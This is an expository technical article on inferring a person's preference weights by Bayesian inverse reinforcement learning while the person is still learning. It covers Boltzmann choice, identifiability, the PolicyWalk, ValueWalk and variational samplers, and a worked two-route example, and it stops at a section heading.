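# Inferring a person's preference weights from demonstrations while the person is still learning

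## The inference problem and what changes while the demonstrator learns

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell offered three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Economists had by then spent more than a decade estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

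Inferring preferences from demonstrations is attractive because people are bad at writing down their own reward functions. Few drivers could say how many extra minutes a pleasant road is worth to them, but their trips give some idea of it. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and route quality improved by 16 to 24 percent.

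The demonstrator is the person or simulated agent who acts, and the observer is the system that sees those actions and estimates the preferences behind them. Most methods assume the demonstrator is stationary, meaning that they act by the same rule throughout. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give everyday cases where this assumption fails. Someone showing a robot how to do a task gets quicker at it, and someone using a music service may not know how much they like a genre until they have tried it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film viewer who samples a range of genres before finding that thrillers suit them best. An observer that assumes this viewer is stationary will wrongly infer that they like every genre they sampled.

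### Rewards, values and noisy choice

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator is in a state s (a situation, such as standing at a junction) and takes an action a (such as turning left). The action and chance determine the next state. The demonstrator receives a reward at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, the measurable properties of an outcome:

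r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

The observer is trying to infer the preference weights, w. Suppose a driver's weights are −1 per minute of travel and +3 per unit of scenery. A 20-minute motorway trip with no scenery scores −20. A 25-minute country road with two units of scenery scores −25 + 6 = −19, which is slightly better, so the driver should take the country road.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Because an action also affects where the demonstrator will be next, its immediate reward can be a poor guide to what to do. A better guide is the action value Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For example, taking a dull road to a good beach has a low immediate reward but a high action value.

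People do not always take the best action, so much of the field works with the Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are likelier but never certain:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow values. With two options whose values differ by d, the probability of taking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). A β of 0 makes both options equally likely. If d is 1, a β of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.73, and a β of 5 gives it 0.99. When β is positive, mistakes become less likely as the value they lose increases.

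Economists instead attribute the randomness to temporary influences that the observer cannot see, such as a mood or a full car park. They assume that the person always picks the best option, but that these influences change the options' values from one occasion to the next. If the influences follow a particular extreme-value distribution, the result is the same formula. Authors also differ over whether to calculate Q as if the demonstrator follows the best possible policy after the first step or their own noisy one. For one-off choices this makes no difference, because there are no later steps.

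### From choices back to weights

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The tool is Bayes' rule:

P(w | actions) = P(actions | w) × P(w) / P(actions)

P(w) is the prior, the observer's opinion of the weights before seeing any actions. P(actions | w) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the person has those weights. The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's opinion after seeing the actions. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

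Suppose an observer knows that β is 1 and thinks it equally likely that option A is worth 1 more than option B or that the two are worth the same. A settled demonstrator picks A. The probability of that choice is 0.73 if A is worth more and 0.50 if the options are equal, so the posterior probability that the demonstrator prefers A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50), or 0.59. After 30 choices, 22 of them for A, it is 0.97. With many weights, the observer cannot list every candidate and uses sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo instead.

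If the demonstrator's policy is stationary, the likelihood of their choices is a product of terms from that one policy, so the order of the record doesn't affect the inference. The observer can also estimate the policy by counting. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the share of visits to a state on which the demonstrator takes an action approaches π(a | s) as the visits accumulate. When the demonstrator is learning, early and late choices come from different policies. The same count then gives an average over those policies, which may match the person's actual policy only briefly or never.

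### What changes during learning

We can model the demonstrator's policy at time t as a Boltzmann policy with its own β and value estimates, so that the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βₜ Q̂ₜ(s, a)). Here Q̂ₜ(s, a) is the demonstrator's current estimate of the action's value, which may be wrong.

The most obvious change is in the person's estimates. A newcomer to a city, for example, learns which roads jam. People can also learn what they themselves enjoy, as the film viewer does. In the model, the viewer's weights existed from the start and the viewer's estimates are getting closer to them, though in everyday speech we would say the viewer is "discovering their preferences".

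β can move too, if the person chooses more and more decisively. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn against taking the Boltzmann formula for a model of learning in itself. It describes a standing inability to pick the best option, and a fully informed demonstrator with a fixed β goes on making the same mistakes at the same rate for ever. A β that grows without limit could represent exploration that dies away. In their own model β stays put and the value estimates converge on the truth.

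The weights can also change. Someone who loved scenic roads at thirty may care only about arriving on time at forty. This is a separate problem, because the observer no longer has a single set of weights to infer. Giles and Chan hold the weights fixed, as do Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Under that assumption, every change in behaviour comes from the estimates or from β.

When Russell introduced the inverse problem to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, quote the question and give a reason to think the answer is yes. They study bandits, problems in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. A demonstrator who has finished learning and always takes the best option shows that the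 others are worse, but not by how much. A learner has to try the others first, and when they give one up is a clue to how much worse it is.

That argument applies most strongly to a perfect expert. A Boltzmann demonstrator who has finished learning still sometimes chooses worse options, and how often depends on how much worse they are. So the benefit of observing the learning phase depends a good deal on how noisy the demonstrator's choices will be afterward.

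### What choices cannot reveal

Some differences between reward functions leave no trace in settled behaviour, however long the record. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the simplest case. Add the same amount to the reward in every state and the person receives some background income whatever they do, so their decisions stay the same. The Boltzmann formula makes this plain when rearranged:

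log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Choice probabilities depend on differences between action values, and a constant drops out of a difference.

Reward shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that attaches a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The demonstrator now gains extra reward on entering a state with a high Φ and loses it on leaving, with the discount taken into account. Along any path these gains and losses cancel, except for the −Φ(s) from the state where the path begins, which is the same whatever the demonstrator does next. All the action values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and the policy doesn't change. Adding a constant to the reward is the case where Φ is equal everywhere. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping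 never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

The reward remains ambiguous even when the demonstrator is noisy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that a Boltzmann policy with a known β determines the reward only up to shaping and up to shifts of reward among an action's possible results that preserve its expected reward. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns for a closely related policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. With ten states and three actions, the observer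 has 20 equations for 30 unknowns. More data does not help because expert behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features helps here because it cuts the number of unknowns and rules out most shaped versions of a reward, which are no longer weighted sums of the same few features. But the inference then depends on the list of features being right. Rawat and Rust give a related warning about a common shortcut in economics, assuming that the reward of one reference action is known. If that assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

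How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Any shaped version of the reward gives the same best policy in the original environment, but in a new one, two reward functions that were indistinguishable before can lead to different behaviour. Cao and colleagues use such differences to identify the reward. They show that an observer can recover it up to a constant by watching someone act on it in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors.

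The remaining ambiguity is the scale of the weights. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in dollars or cents, which makes no difference to what an optimal agent does. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, scale affects behavior only in combination with β. Doubling all the weights doubles every action value, but halving β at the same time leaves the products βQ unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell strong preferences acted on erratically from mild preferences acted on consistently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that scaling and shaping together correspond exactly to multiplying the total reward of a whole course of action by a positive number and adding a constant. Observers usually fix β in advance or fix the size of the weights.

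These limits apply to inference from a settled policy, and observing someone who is still learning can sometimes overcome them. For example, a learner might start out valuing every option at zero and revise only the values of options they try. Adding 10 to every reward would make whatever they try first look far better than anything untried, so they may stick with it for a long time. The constant therefore affects the learner's choices, although it made no difference to the settled person's. Giles and Chan built a small environment in which several shaped rewards gave identical settled behaviour but could still be told apart from a learner's choices.

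### A running example

Consider a person who chooses again and again between options A and B, say two routes to work. A has one unit of a feature that B lacks, and the person's weight on that feature is 1, so the true value difference is 1. β is 1 throughout. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation, so reward and action value coincide. At the start the person believes the two options to be equally good, and after each choice the believed difference moves a tenth of the remaining way towards the truth. Before choice t, counting from 0, the believed difference is

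gₜ = 1 − 0.9ᵗ

and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−gₜ)).

| Choice t | Believed difference gₜ | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The update is a simplified form of Q-learning, a standard rule in which each new experience moves an estimate by a fraction of its error. Unlike in real life, the person learns about the difference between the routes after every choice, as if they also found out how the other route went. The payoffs also have no noise, so the person's beliefs change in the same way whichever route they take.

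The probability of choosing A rises to 0.73 and levels off. Even with full knowledge, this person takes the worse route on about 27 mornings in 100, because β has not changed. An observer who arrived around choice 5 and assumed the person had finished learning would see them choose A about 60 percent of the time and infer a difference of 0.41, less than half the true value.

Learning does not by itself remove the trade-off between β and the weights. If the weight is w and the person's beliefs start from zero, the believed difference before choice t is w(1 − 0.9ᵗ), and the choice probabilities depend on β and w only through their product. A weight of 0.5 with a β of 2 would therefore produce the same probabilities at every step as a weight of 1 with a β of 1. If the person instead began with a mistaken belief of known size, an observer could infer β from the early choices and w from the later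 ones.

The observer also can't tell from the choices which quantity is changing. Someone who knew from the start that the difference was 1, but whose β rose from 0 along the curve 1 − 0.9ᵗ, would produce the same column of probabilities. So would someone with a constant β whose weight itself grew along that curve. With more options, the observer can sometimes tell a corrected belief from a rising β, because in one-off choices a corrected belief can reverse the ranking of the options, while a rising β multiplies every gap by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. With two options and a steadily rising probability, the observer has to assume which quantity is changing.

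### Four views of the changing policy

An observer can handle the demonstrator's learning in four ways. The first is to treat the demonstrator as if they had finished learning, fit the stationary model to the whole record, and rely on later choices to outweigh the early errors. The second is to include the learning process in the likelihood and judge each choice by what a person with the supposed weights would have believed at that point. The third is to assume that the demonstrator is getting better at pursuing what they want, and infer the weights from the direction in which the policy changes. The fourth is to assume only that the demonstrator does well on average, with a loss per choice that shrinks towards zero, without specifying a learning rule.

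## How Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning samples preference weights

Each of these views keeps, changes or drops some part of the calculation that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes for a stationary demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assume first that the demonstrator is trying to collect as much reward as possible, and second that the demonstrator's policy depends neither on the time nor on what happened at earlier steps. The demonstrator may have learned the policy by trial and error, but must have finished learning before the observer starts recording. Someone who still takes random actions to explore breaks the first assumption.

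### The posterior and its missing constant

Suppose the observer has recorded n choices, with action aₜ in state sₜ. If β is known, the posterior is

P(w | actions) = (1/Z) × P(w) × Πₜ [ exp(β Q\*(sₜ, aₜ; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(sₜ, b; w)) ]

The symbol Π denotes a product with one factor for each choice. Q\*(s, a; w) is the value, to someone with weights w, of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every w, so they cancel.

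Z, the denominator in Bayes' rule, is hard to compute. The observer has to add up the prior times the likelihood over every possible w, and there is usually no formula for that sum. For example, if the person choosing between options A and B is now fully informed and picks A on 73 of 100 occasions, the likelihood with β equal to 1 is exp(73w) / (1 + exp(w))¹⁰⁰. When this is multiplied by a bell-shaped prior, no standard formula gives the area under the resulting curve.

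For one weight this hardly matters, because a computer can add up the curve at a hundred points. Ten weights at the same spacing would need 100¹⁰ points. When choices have later consequences, each point also takes a lot of computation, because the best course of action depends on the weights and the observer has to solve a planning problem to get Q\* for each candidate w.

### Comparing two candidates at a time

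Z is the same for every w, so it cancels when the observer divides the posterior probability of one candidate by that of another. Metropolis-Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, uses only these ratios. It starts from some value of w and proposes a nearby one. If the proposed value has a higher posterior probability, the chain moves there. If it has a lower one, the chain moves with probability equal to the proposed value's posterior probability divided by the current value's. Otherwise, it stays and counts the current value again.

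In the example with 73 choices of A, suppose the prior is flat and the chain is at w = 0.5. A proposal of w = 1 makes the observed choices about 13 times more probable, so the chain moves there. From w = 1, it would accept a proposal of 0.5 about 8 percent of the time and a proposal of 1.2 about 67 percent of the time. Because the chain is about 13 times as likely to accept a move from 0.5 to 1 as a move back, in the long run it spends about 13 times as long at 1. The values it visits therefore form a sample from the posterior, even though the observer never calculated Z.

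This simple version assumes that the chain is as likely to propose w′ from w as w from w′. The general rule corrects for lopsided proposals. Write f(w) for the prior times the likelihood, and g(w′ | w) for the probability of proposing w′ from w. The chain then moves with probability

min{ 1, [f(w′) / g(w′ | w)] / [f(w) / g(w | w′)] }

The observer usually discards the first stretch of the chain, known as the burn-in or warm-up, because it still depends on the starting point. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) explains that large random jumps mostly land on improbable values, which the chain rejects, while small jumps give a long run of nearly identical samples.

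### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, applies this procedure to reward functions while trying to avoid solving the planning problem from scratch each time. In its original form it gives every state its own reward and moves on a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Pick a starting reward vector and find its optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's values and switching to any action that would do better.
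2. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random as the candidate.
3. Calculate the action values of the current policy under the candidate rewards.
4. If some action now beats the one that the policy recommends, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
5. Accept or reject the candidate by comparing posteriors, then return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 save computation. As long as the policy stays the same, its action values are a linear function of the rewards, so the observer can update them with matrix arithmetic. When the optimal policy changes, the new one is usually close to the old one, so policy iteration needs only a few rounds. The same walk can sample feature weights, with one dimension per feature instead of one per state.

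The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states matter little, and one with two peaks when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. Once the chain has run, the average of the sampled rewards is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an assistant acting on the demonstrator's behalf, but uncertain which reward is right, minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for that average.

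Ramachandran and Amir write the original likelihood as exp(β × the sum of the observed actions' values) divided by a constant, which they ignore when sampling. This is a problem because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula depends on the rewards. Adding c to the reward in every state raises every action value by c/(1 − γ), which leaves a Boltzmann policy unchanged but raises the score they compute. With γ at 0.9, β at 1 and 100 observed choices, adding 0.1 to every reward multiplies the score by e¹⁰⁰. Only the prior's upper limit stops the rewards from drifting upward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this likelihood an ad hoc choice and "probably the weakest point" of the method. ValueWalk and other later methods keep the full denominator.

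The original paper's speed guarantee also covers only posteriors within a limited distance of the prior. With N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within a distance ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With β fixed, smaller rewards mean noisier choices, though Ramachandran and Amir regard the condition as harmless because rescaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. In their proof, the condition keeps the log of the score within a fixed range, so no reward function can be more than a fixed factor more probable than any other. A sharply peaked posterior, which an observer hopes to get from a long record, can therefore fall outside the guarantee.

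### Sampling β together with the weights

So far we have assumed that the observer knows β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat it as unknown and sample it jointly with the reward function. Their sampler draws a candidate reward function from its prior and a candidate β from a gamma distribution, which produces only positive values. It then solves for the action values, forms the Boltzmann policy and calculates the probability of the observed actions under that policy.

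Candidates drawn from the prior already appear in proportion to their prior probability, so the priors cancel in the general acceptance rule and the chain compares only the likelihoods. (The paper's pseudocode divides by the prior density once more, which does not follow from the paper's general rule.) Drawing from the prior is easy to program but becomes inefficient as evidence accumulates. If the prior on a weight has a standard deviation of 10 and the posterior has one of 0.07, only about one draw in 90 lands near the posterior's peak, and this fraction shrinks with each additional weight.

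Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that 10,000 samples, with the first 2,000 as burn-in, were enough for their test problems. An agent that acted optimally on the inferred rewards did better than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function, because it pursued the same goals without the noise. Their implementation of PolicyWalk improved only slightly on the reward function it started from, which they attribute to its restrictive prior.

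Sampling β and the weights w jointly leaves the trade-off between β and the scale of w in place. A longer record narrows down the product βw, but the priors still determine how that product divides between β and w. If both priors are wide, the posterior for w stays wide however many choices the observer sees.

The observer can avoid this by fixing a unit. If a driver's weight on a minute of travel is −1 by definition, the weight on scenery is measured in minutes, and β describes how reliably the driver picks the better trip. The observer can then learn about both from the driver's choices. An observer who instead fixes β at twice its true value will infer weights half their true size.

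### Starting from action values

Both samplers begin with a candidate reward and work out the action values, which is the expensive direction. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues reverse it in a method called ValueWalk. Given a full table of optimal action values, the reward follows in one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the immediate reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an action worth 12 that leads to a state whose best action is worth 10 has an immediate reward of 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. The observer doesn't need to do any planning, because the candidate table already contains the future values.

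At each step, ValueWalk proposes a table of action values, uses it directly in the Boltzmann likelihood, derives the rewards from it and looks up their prior probability. It then accepts or rejects the values and rewards together. The prior is a density over rewards, but the chain moves among action values, and equal-sized regions of one do not correspond to equal-sized regions of the other. A determinant corrects for this, though Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice.

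Working with values also makes it easy to calculate the gradient of the posterior, the direction in which it rises fastest. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this gradient to propose new samples. It treats the current sample as a ball on a surface that is lower where the posterior is higher, pushes the ball in a random direction and follows its path for a while. The ball can travel far and still end up somewhere probable, so the chain accepts most proposals and successive samples are less alike.

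Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on grid worlds, small maps where an agent moves from square to square. They measured the time per effective sample, counting a run of similar samples as fewer independent ones. To separate the effects of the two improvements, they also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
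|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246 |

With 144 states, the better proposals alone make sampling about 13 times faster, and starting from values makes it another 24 times faster. On the smallest map, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk gave matching posteriors.

On that small map, the demonstrator always heads for a corner square where the task ends. The corner's reward could be positive, or it could be mildly negative with every other square worse, so that the demonstrator goes there to end the task. A single estimate can represent only one of these explanations, but the posterior includes both. It also shows how the rewards are related, since the corner's reward is negative only in samples where the other squares have negative rewards too.

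ValueWalk needs as many free rewards as there are values in the table, so when the reward depends only on the state, it uses one value per state. A reward built from a few features is harder to handle, because most tables of values imply rewards that are not a weighted sum of those features. An observer who wants to sample the weights themselves therefore cannot use ValueWalk's calculation of rewards from values without modification. A PolicyWalk-style walk over the weights is more direct, and with only a few weights it has fewer dimensions to explore.

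### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

A quicker approach is to choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjust the mean and spread until the result is as close as possible to the posterior. This is variational inference, which turns sampling into an optimisation problem. The fitted distribution q should make the observed actions probable without straying too far from the prior, so the observer maximises

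(average log-likelihood under q) − (divergence of q from the prior)

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one distribution is from another.

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) presents AVRIL, a method that makes Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning work for large problems. Chan and van der Schaar point out that when only deep neural networks can solve the planning problem, a single solution can take hours, and a sampler would need thousands of solutions. AVRIL instead trains two networks at once. One gives a mean and variance for the reward, and the other gives a single estimate of the action values. A penalty with strength λ keeps the two consistent. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues report that on three simulated control tasks, AVRIL took one to five minutes and ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours.

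AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the action values and ties the rewards to it, although many different sets of action values would explain the same behaviour. As a result, it greatly understates the uncertainty about the rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with QVIRL, a method that fits a joint bell-shaped distribution over all the action values, including how they vary together. This matters because choices reveal only differences between values, and an observer can be very unsure of two values but still confident about which is larger.

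QVIRL then computes the reward with the same subtraction as ValueWalk. The maximum of several normally distributed values is not normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution of nearly the same mean and variance. It also approximates the average Boltzmann probability.

The researchers tested the methods on 100 random grid worlds with 64 states and five short demonstrations each, using a long ValueWalk run as the reference. A well-calibrated 90 percent interval should contain the true reward about 90 percent of the time. The last column gives the score of an agent that acted on the average inferred reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

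| Method | True rewards inside the 90 percent interval | Distance from reference posterior | Score of resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 0.49 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 1.70 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though the researchers had tuned λ in its favour. In a smaller test, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 brought back the prior. QVIRL came close to the reference on average but was further from it in the tails. The researchers also used each method to find a cautious policy, one that does as well as possible in the worst tenth of cases. On those cases, QVIRL's policy scored 50 and ValueWalk's scored 62. However, QVIRL can handle much larger problems than ValueWalk, including two Atari games with only the screen image as input.

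The observer in these tests was given the true β and correctly assumed a stationary demonstrator, so the 90 percent figure is evidence only that QVIRL approximates the posterior well when the model is correct. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong values of β. With little data, its predictions were best when β was set for a noisier demonstrator than the real one. They judge that slightly underestimating β is generally safer than overestimating it.

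### How fast the posterior narrows

For a stationary demonstrator, the observer can use Fisher information to work out in advance how much a given number of choices will reveal about the preference weight. Fisher information measures how strongly the log-likelihood of a choice responds to a small change in the weight, and is calculated by averaging the squared slope of the log-likelihood over the choices the person might make.

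In the two-option example, let p be the probability of choosing A, so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βw)). If the person chooses A, the slope is β(1 − p), and if they choose B, it is −βp. Weighting the squares by their probabilities gives

I = p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

With β and w both equal to 1, p is 0.73 and each choice carries an information of 0.197. Independent choices add up, so n choices carry n times as much. Once this outweighs the prior, the posterior is close to a bell curve with standard deviation

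1 / √(n β²p(1 − p))

The uncertainty is about 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.07 after 1,000. It falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many choices.

The formula also shows how the person's noise affects the inference. At a β of 0.1, the person chooses almost at random, and the standard deviation after 100 choices would be about 2, twice the weight itself. It is smallest, about 0.15, when β is near 2.4. At a β of 10, the person almost never picks B. A hundred choices will most likely all be A, which shows that A is better by a good margin but puts hardly any upper limit on the margin. (The bell-curve approximation fails here, because the posterior has a long tail toward large values.)

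With several features and one-off choices, Fisher information is a table with a row and a column for each weight. It equals β² times the covariance of the features among the options, weighted by how often the person picks each option. If scenic roads are always ten minutes longer per unit of scenery, the two weights can change together in a certain direction without affecting any choice. The Fisher information in that direction is zero, so the posterior stays as wide as the prior allows. Observing a choice that includes a detour that breaks this pattern may provide more information about the weights than another thousand ordinary trips.

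How much an observer learns depends on where demonstrations start as well as on the number of choices observed. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) let an observer decide where each demonstration should start. They measured the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the posterior, which falls as the distribution becomes more concentrated. Their map included a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there have the same result, so the demonstrator acts at random and the observer learns nothing. An earlier method, which selected squares where the demonstrator's actions were hard to predict, chose the jail every time. Choosing the starting square by the expected reduction in entropy worked much better.

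An observer may also be able to choose the right action long before it knows the weights. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant that knows one action is worse than another in a given state does not need to know how much worse to choose well there. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) use this idea to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. For every sampled reward function, they calculate how much the robot's current policy would lose compared with the best policy, and stop collecting demonstrations when nearly all of these losses are small. On a grid of 25 squares with four features, the upper bounds on the loss were close to zero after five or six demonstrations. These demonstrations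 were optimal, which favours quick results.

### Where the posterior ends up

A narrow posterior is useful only if it is centred near the true weights. A consistency theorem guarantees that the posterior will concentrate around them with unlimited data. This happens in the two-option example because the share of A choices approaches p, and with a known β only one weight produces that p.

An observer can generally do no better than identify the set of all reward functions that produce the same behaviour as the true one. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind, which they describe as the first for a Bayesian method in this field. Their observer has demonstrations from earlier tasks whose rewards are known. It estimates the likelihood of a new action from what demonstrators with similar rewards did in similar states, instead of using the Boltzmann formula.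 As the number of demonstrations of both the old and the new tasks grows without limit, nearly all the posterior probability goes to rewards that predict almost the same behaviour as the true one.

The theorem requires that the prior give some probability to rewards whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the truth, that the possible rewards form a closed and bounded set, and that the earlier tasks cover that set well. Mandyam and colleagues also note that it does not establish how fast the posterior concentrates.

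The relative probabilities of equivalent rewards depend only on the prior, because these rewards all fit the data equally well. Two observers with different priors can therefore see the same unlimited demonstrations, agree completely about what the person will do in this environment, and still disagree about the weights. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is fixed. If the policy is changing, the posterior has no single distribution of behaviour to converge on from the start, and the formula for Fisher information must also change.

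### Uncertainty about the person and error in the chain

A sampler's output contains two kinds of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about the person, which only more evidence can reduce. After 100 choices in the two-option example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.23. The second is sampling error, which arises because the observer approximates the posterior with a finite number of samples. With 1,000 effective samples, the sampling error in the estimated average weight is about 0.23/√1,000, or 0.007, and running the chain for longer reduces it.

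Sampling error is most troublesome for rare outcomes, because few samples fall in the tails. Trinh and colleagues want an upper bound that the loss of the robot's policy will stay below with 95 percent probability. If 1,000 samples are sorted from smallest to largest loss, the 950th estimates this bound, but it may be too low because the chain may have missed some of the larger losses. They therefore calculate how far up the list they must go to be 95 percent sure of covering the true value, which is roughly the 961st sample. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but neighbouring samples in a chain are usually alike, so the safe position is somewhat higher.

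If two separate groups of weights explain the behaviour well, a chain may stay with one group for its whole run and give a narrow but misleading answer, which more precise arithmetic will not reveal. The common check is to start several chains in different places and compare the variation between them with the variation within each. The resulting statistic, R̂, is close to 1 when the chains agree, though they may all have missed the same region. In the ValueWalk tests on the smallest map, R̂ was at most 1.01 for every reward.

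Variational methods add another source of error, the gap between the true posterior and the best-fitting member of the chosen family. Running the optimiser for longer does not close this gap, and more demonstrations may not either. Bajgar and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave ValueWalk and AVRIL more and more demonstrations on the control tasks. ValueWalk's predictions of the demonstrator's actions became more certain and more accurate, while AVRIL's tended to become less certain.

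## First view: treat the demonstrator as settled and let early errors wash out

The simplest of the four views is to ignore the person's learning and keep the fixed-policy likelihood. Current methods such as QVIRL (Bajgar et al.) still start from this likelihood, although a learner's next choice depends on what happened last time.

The observer has good reason to ignore the learning anyway. In the running example, the learner at first takes the worse route, B, more often than a fully informed person would, but this adds only about 2.2 B choices in total, however long the record gets. To correct for them, the observer would need a theory of what the person believed at the start, how fast they update and whether they explore on purpose, and any part of that theory could be wrong. The fixed-policy likelihood requires no such theory, and all the usual samplers work with it unchanged.

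Treating the demonstrator as settled requires the person's beliefs to be correct. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong identifying assumption. Choices depend on both wants and beliefs, so an observer who knows one can work out the other. In Rawat and Rust's example, professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so researchers could use the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. A fixed-policy observer instead takes the beliefs as given and attributes everything else to preference. If a newcomer doesn't take a fast road because they have never heard of it, the observer will infer that they dislike it.

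### What happens in the running example

With two options and a known β, the fixed-policy estimate of the weight is the log of the ratio of A choices to B choices, divided by β. The true weight is 1. If each option turns up as often as expected, the observer gets these results:

| Choices observed | Estimated weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
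| 200 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The estimate is always too low, but the error soon becomes small compared with the uncertainty. Once the person has nearly finished learning, the shortfall after n choices is about 11/n, while the standard deviation is about 2.3/√n. The shortfall is never much more than one standard deviation, and by 200 choices it is about a third of one. So an observer who wrongly assumes the demonstrator is settled gets a posterior that is slightly off-centre but not badly misleading.

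### Practice, discarding and down-weighting

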